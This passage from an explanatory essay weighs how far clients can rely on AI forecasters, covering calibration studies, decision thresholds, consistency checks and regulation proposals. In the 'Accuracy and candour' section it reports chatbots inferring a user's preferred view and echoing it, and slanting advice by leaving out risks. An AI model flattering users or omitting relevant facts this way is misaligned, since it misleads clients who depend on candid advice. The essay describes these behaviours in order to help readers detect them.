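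With only 30 projects, the 95% interval is about 0.52 to 0.87 for a correlation of 0.74, and about 0.11 to 0.70 for one of 0.45. The best of several models probably had some luck, but several scored above 0.60, so luck is unlikely to explain the whole lead. These results are good evidence that AI can help an investor choose between projects, but much weaker evidence that it could tell a founder how to improve one, because the models only had to predict success.

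In *AI-augmented predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2025), 991 people made forecasts with help from one of two GPT-4 Turbo assistants or a weaker model that gave no numerical forecasts. One assistant followed the methods of superforecasters, and the other was designed to give bad advice, by being overconfident and ignoring base rates. Both improved people's accuracy by similar amounts compared with the weaker model. When one question with extreme answers was excluded, the improvement was 41% with the superforecasting assistant and 29% with the overconfident one.

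The experiment used only six questions, so the gap between the assistants is uncertain. The overconfident assistant may have helped because people without a number to start from were even further off. So even if AI advice improves a client's forecasts, the client can't conclude that the adviser is well calibrated.

### Accuracy and candour

An adviser can mislead a client by leaving out relevant facts, even if everything it reports is correct. Suppose a project faces ten independent risks, each with a 10% chance of sinking it. An adviser that favors going ahead mentions only three of them, giving the correct 10% for each. The client calculates a 27% chance of failure (1 − 0.9³), but the real chance is 65% (1 − 0.9¹⁰). The omission doesn't worsen the adviser's Brier score, which covers only the forecasts the adviser gave.

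AI systems can slant their advice without any plan to deceive. Astral Codex Ten complains that a chatbot asked for its opinion may infer the user's view from earlier chats and repeat it. A manager who has spent a week praising a proposed takeover to a chatbot may then get a list of accurate reasons to go ahead. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, adds that experts and language models "share a talent for plausible self-justification", so a convincing explanation is poor evidence of candour.

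Astral Codex Ten also makes a case for trusting AI forecasters more than prediction markets, where some people profit by exploiting the wording of a question. An AI system has no money at stake, but the company that sells it might, and Harford worries about the world's most powerful companies controlling the systems that produce accurate forecasts. Forecasts can also change what people do. A widely trusted forecast that a bank will fail could start a run that makes the bank fail, and this would improve the forecaster's record.

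### When an error reverses the decision

An imperfect forecast can still lead to the right choice. Suppose protection costs 20 and prevents a loss of 100. Without protection, the expected loss is 100 times the probability of the event, so protection is worth buying when that probability exceeds 20%. In general, the threshold is the cost of protection divided by the loss it prevents.

If an AI system estimates a 30% chance of losing 100, the expected loss is 30, and paying 20 to avoid it appears to save 10. If the real chance is only 15%, the expected loss is 15, and the protection costs 5 more than it saves on average. Over 100 such decisions, the client would spend 2,000 to avoid losses of about 1,500.

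Some much larger errors would do no harm. The table shows how much each error increases the expected Brier score (0 to 1) and how much the client loses because of it.

| Stated | True | Increase in Brier score | Client's choice | Average cost of the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 15% | 0.0225 | Buys, wrongly | 5 |
| 15% | 30% | 0.0225 | Doesn't buy, wrongly | 10 |
| 90% | 60% | 0.09 | Buys, rightly | 0 |

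The forecast of 90% has the worst Brier score but causes no loss, because both 90% and 60% are above the threshold. Errors near a client's own threshold therefore matter most to that client. *Probability Contracts* (2026) tests AI models this way, measuring the error in each probability separately from the loss caused by the resulting action.

Often the client doesn't know whether the 30% is right. If the real chance is equally likely to be 30% or 15%, the client should use the average, 22.5%, and buy protection for 20. A client who knew the real chance would buy protection only if it was 30% and would otherwise accept an expected loss of 15, for an average cost of 17.5. Checking the forecast first is therefore worth up to 2.5. When the system has a long enough record on similar questions, recalibration is a cheap way to check.

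The calculation also assumes that protection always works, which is a forecast about cause and effect. If protection only lowers the chance of the loss from p to q, it is worth buying when the expected saving, 100 × (p − q), exceeds its price of 20. For the company with a shaky supplier, a backup cuts the risk from 50% to 20%, which saves 30 on average, so it is worth buying at 20. For the company with a solid supplier, a backup is worth only 5, which is less than it costs.

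The probability at which action becomes worthwhile is much lower for disasters because the losses are so large, so even small errors in a forecast can change the decision. On the institute's dashboard, forecasts of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2050 ranged from 1.5% for Claude Opus 5 to 7.5% for GPT-6 Astra. A safety measure that is worthwhile only above 5% would be justified under GPT-6 Astra's forecast but not under Claude Opus 5's.

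*Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (Abaluck, 2026) proposes that an outside agency use AI models' forecasts to regulate AI companies. The models would read the companies' code and research notes and estimate the chance of specific dangerous events, such as a biological disaster, if development continued. A high enough estimate would trigger regulation before anything went wrong. The main risk is false alarms. In the simulated cities, the models' forecasts for rare events averaged 5% or more, several times the true chance, so a trigger set at 5% would have gone off repeatedly. A much higher trigger might miss a real danger, so the agency would first have to test its models on rare events.

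### Wide use or caution

The best argument for using AI forecasts widely now is that most clients have nothing better. In the 2026 contests, teams of AI systems were about as accurate as professional forecasters and cost far less. Astral Codex Ten asked FutureSearch's system how likely it was that the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. The system took five minutes, cost $8, and gave a probability of 7%, citing 212 sources. A rival system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster estimated 5 to 10%. Their agreement is mildly reassuring, but forecasters who read the same articles can make the same mistake, and nobody will know the answer until 2040.

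AI's speed also makes new kinds of analysis possible. *World modeling the US vs Anthropic standoff on Claude Fable* used AI to research 33 linked questions about a dispute between the US government and an AI company. A human crowd would have needed weeks, and its answers would have come too late to help people planning around the dispute.

Human advice is often vague as well as slow. In Harvard Kennedy School's *How should policymakers use forecasting* (2026), Tetlock says that experts favour phrases like "a distinct possibility", which can mean anything from 20% to 80%. A client whose threshold for acting is 50% can't tell from such a phrase whether the threshold has been met, but could at least compare a stated 40% with it and score the forecast later.

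The case for caution is strongest for decisions unlike anything in the contests. Astral Codex Ten asked two AI systems how likely the US and China were to sign a treaty to slow down AI, with cryptographic checks on data centres. One put the chance at 1% and the other at 2.2%. The author's movement is funding work towards such a treaty, and he stayed hopeful because he thought the question was probably outside what these systems are good at. He may be right, given their record on questions about AI. But he admits that he rejected the AI forecasters the first time they seriously challenged his worldview, and clients who trust AI only when it agrees with them gain nothing from its accuracy.

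A client who hands over the forecast can also lose some understanding. Harford compares it with having a language model write an essay, which lets the user skip the thinking that drafting requires. A planning exercise brings experts and decision-makers together to think through possible futures, and they may learn more from that discussion than from the final number. In the Harvard discussion, the disaster specialist Juliette Kayyem wanted prediction to take her "up to the point of decision", with a human responsible for what happens next.

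The case for using AI widely is stronger for small, frequent decisions whose outcomes soon become known. A retailer that asks AI which deliveries will be late can compare hundreds of forecasts with what happens, and each mistake does little harm. Decisions about a merger or a war don't allow this kind of repeated testing. AI advice on them is still worth buying, since it is cheap and may reveal a risk that everyone missed, but it shouldn't be the only basis for the decision.

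### Checks before relying on the advice

The client should work out the threshold before asking for a forecast. Otherwise they may be tempted to call 30% high or low depending on which answer they want. They should also avoid telling the system which option they prefer.

The next step is to ask for the probability of the bad outcome under each option, including doing nothing, and to check that the answers are consistent. Suppose the system gives a 30% chance of a production halt overall, 40% if there is a strike and 35% if there isn't. These can't all be right, because the overall figure has to lie between the other two. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) gives a similar example, in which a system says that a candidate has a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. At least one of the forecasts is wrong, and the client has to compare the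 evidence behind them to judge which.

This check doesn't require knowing the outcomes, so it works even for events decades away. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) found that consistency varies considerably between recent models and that one model was less consistent on more demanding forecasts of share prices. Asking about related events together may make a system's answers more consistent, so a client can first ask in separate chats to check for contradictions, then ask for all the probabilities at once. Passing the test is only weak evidence of accuracy, since a system that gives every coin flip and every war a 50% chance is also consistent.

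For any claim that an action will help, the client should ask what else could explain the pattern behind the claim, then repeat the forecast for cases that match their own. The manufacturer would ask about companies with equally unreliable suppliers. If the forecast concerns fast growth, the client should check the upper end of the range separately, because the most capable models sometimes overshoot enormously.

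The client should then look for the system's record of scored forecasts on the same kind of question. For business questions with no prediction market, the system should have made those forecasts without seeing a market price. If no such record exists, the system's general capability is a reason to consult it but not to rely heavily on its exact numbers.

Candour is the hardest part to check. The client can ask a second system, from a different company, to list the options and risks the first one left out. They can also start a new chat, claim to favour the opposite choice and see whether the recommendation changes. If it does, the first answer was probably based more on the client's opinion than on the evidence.
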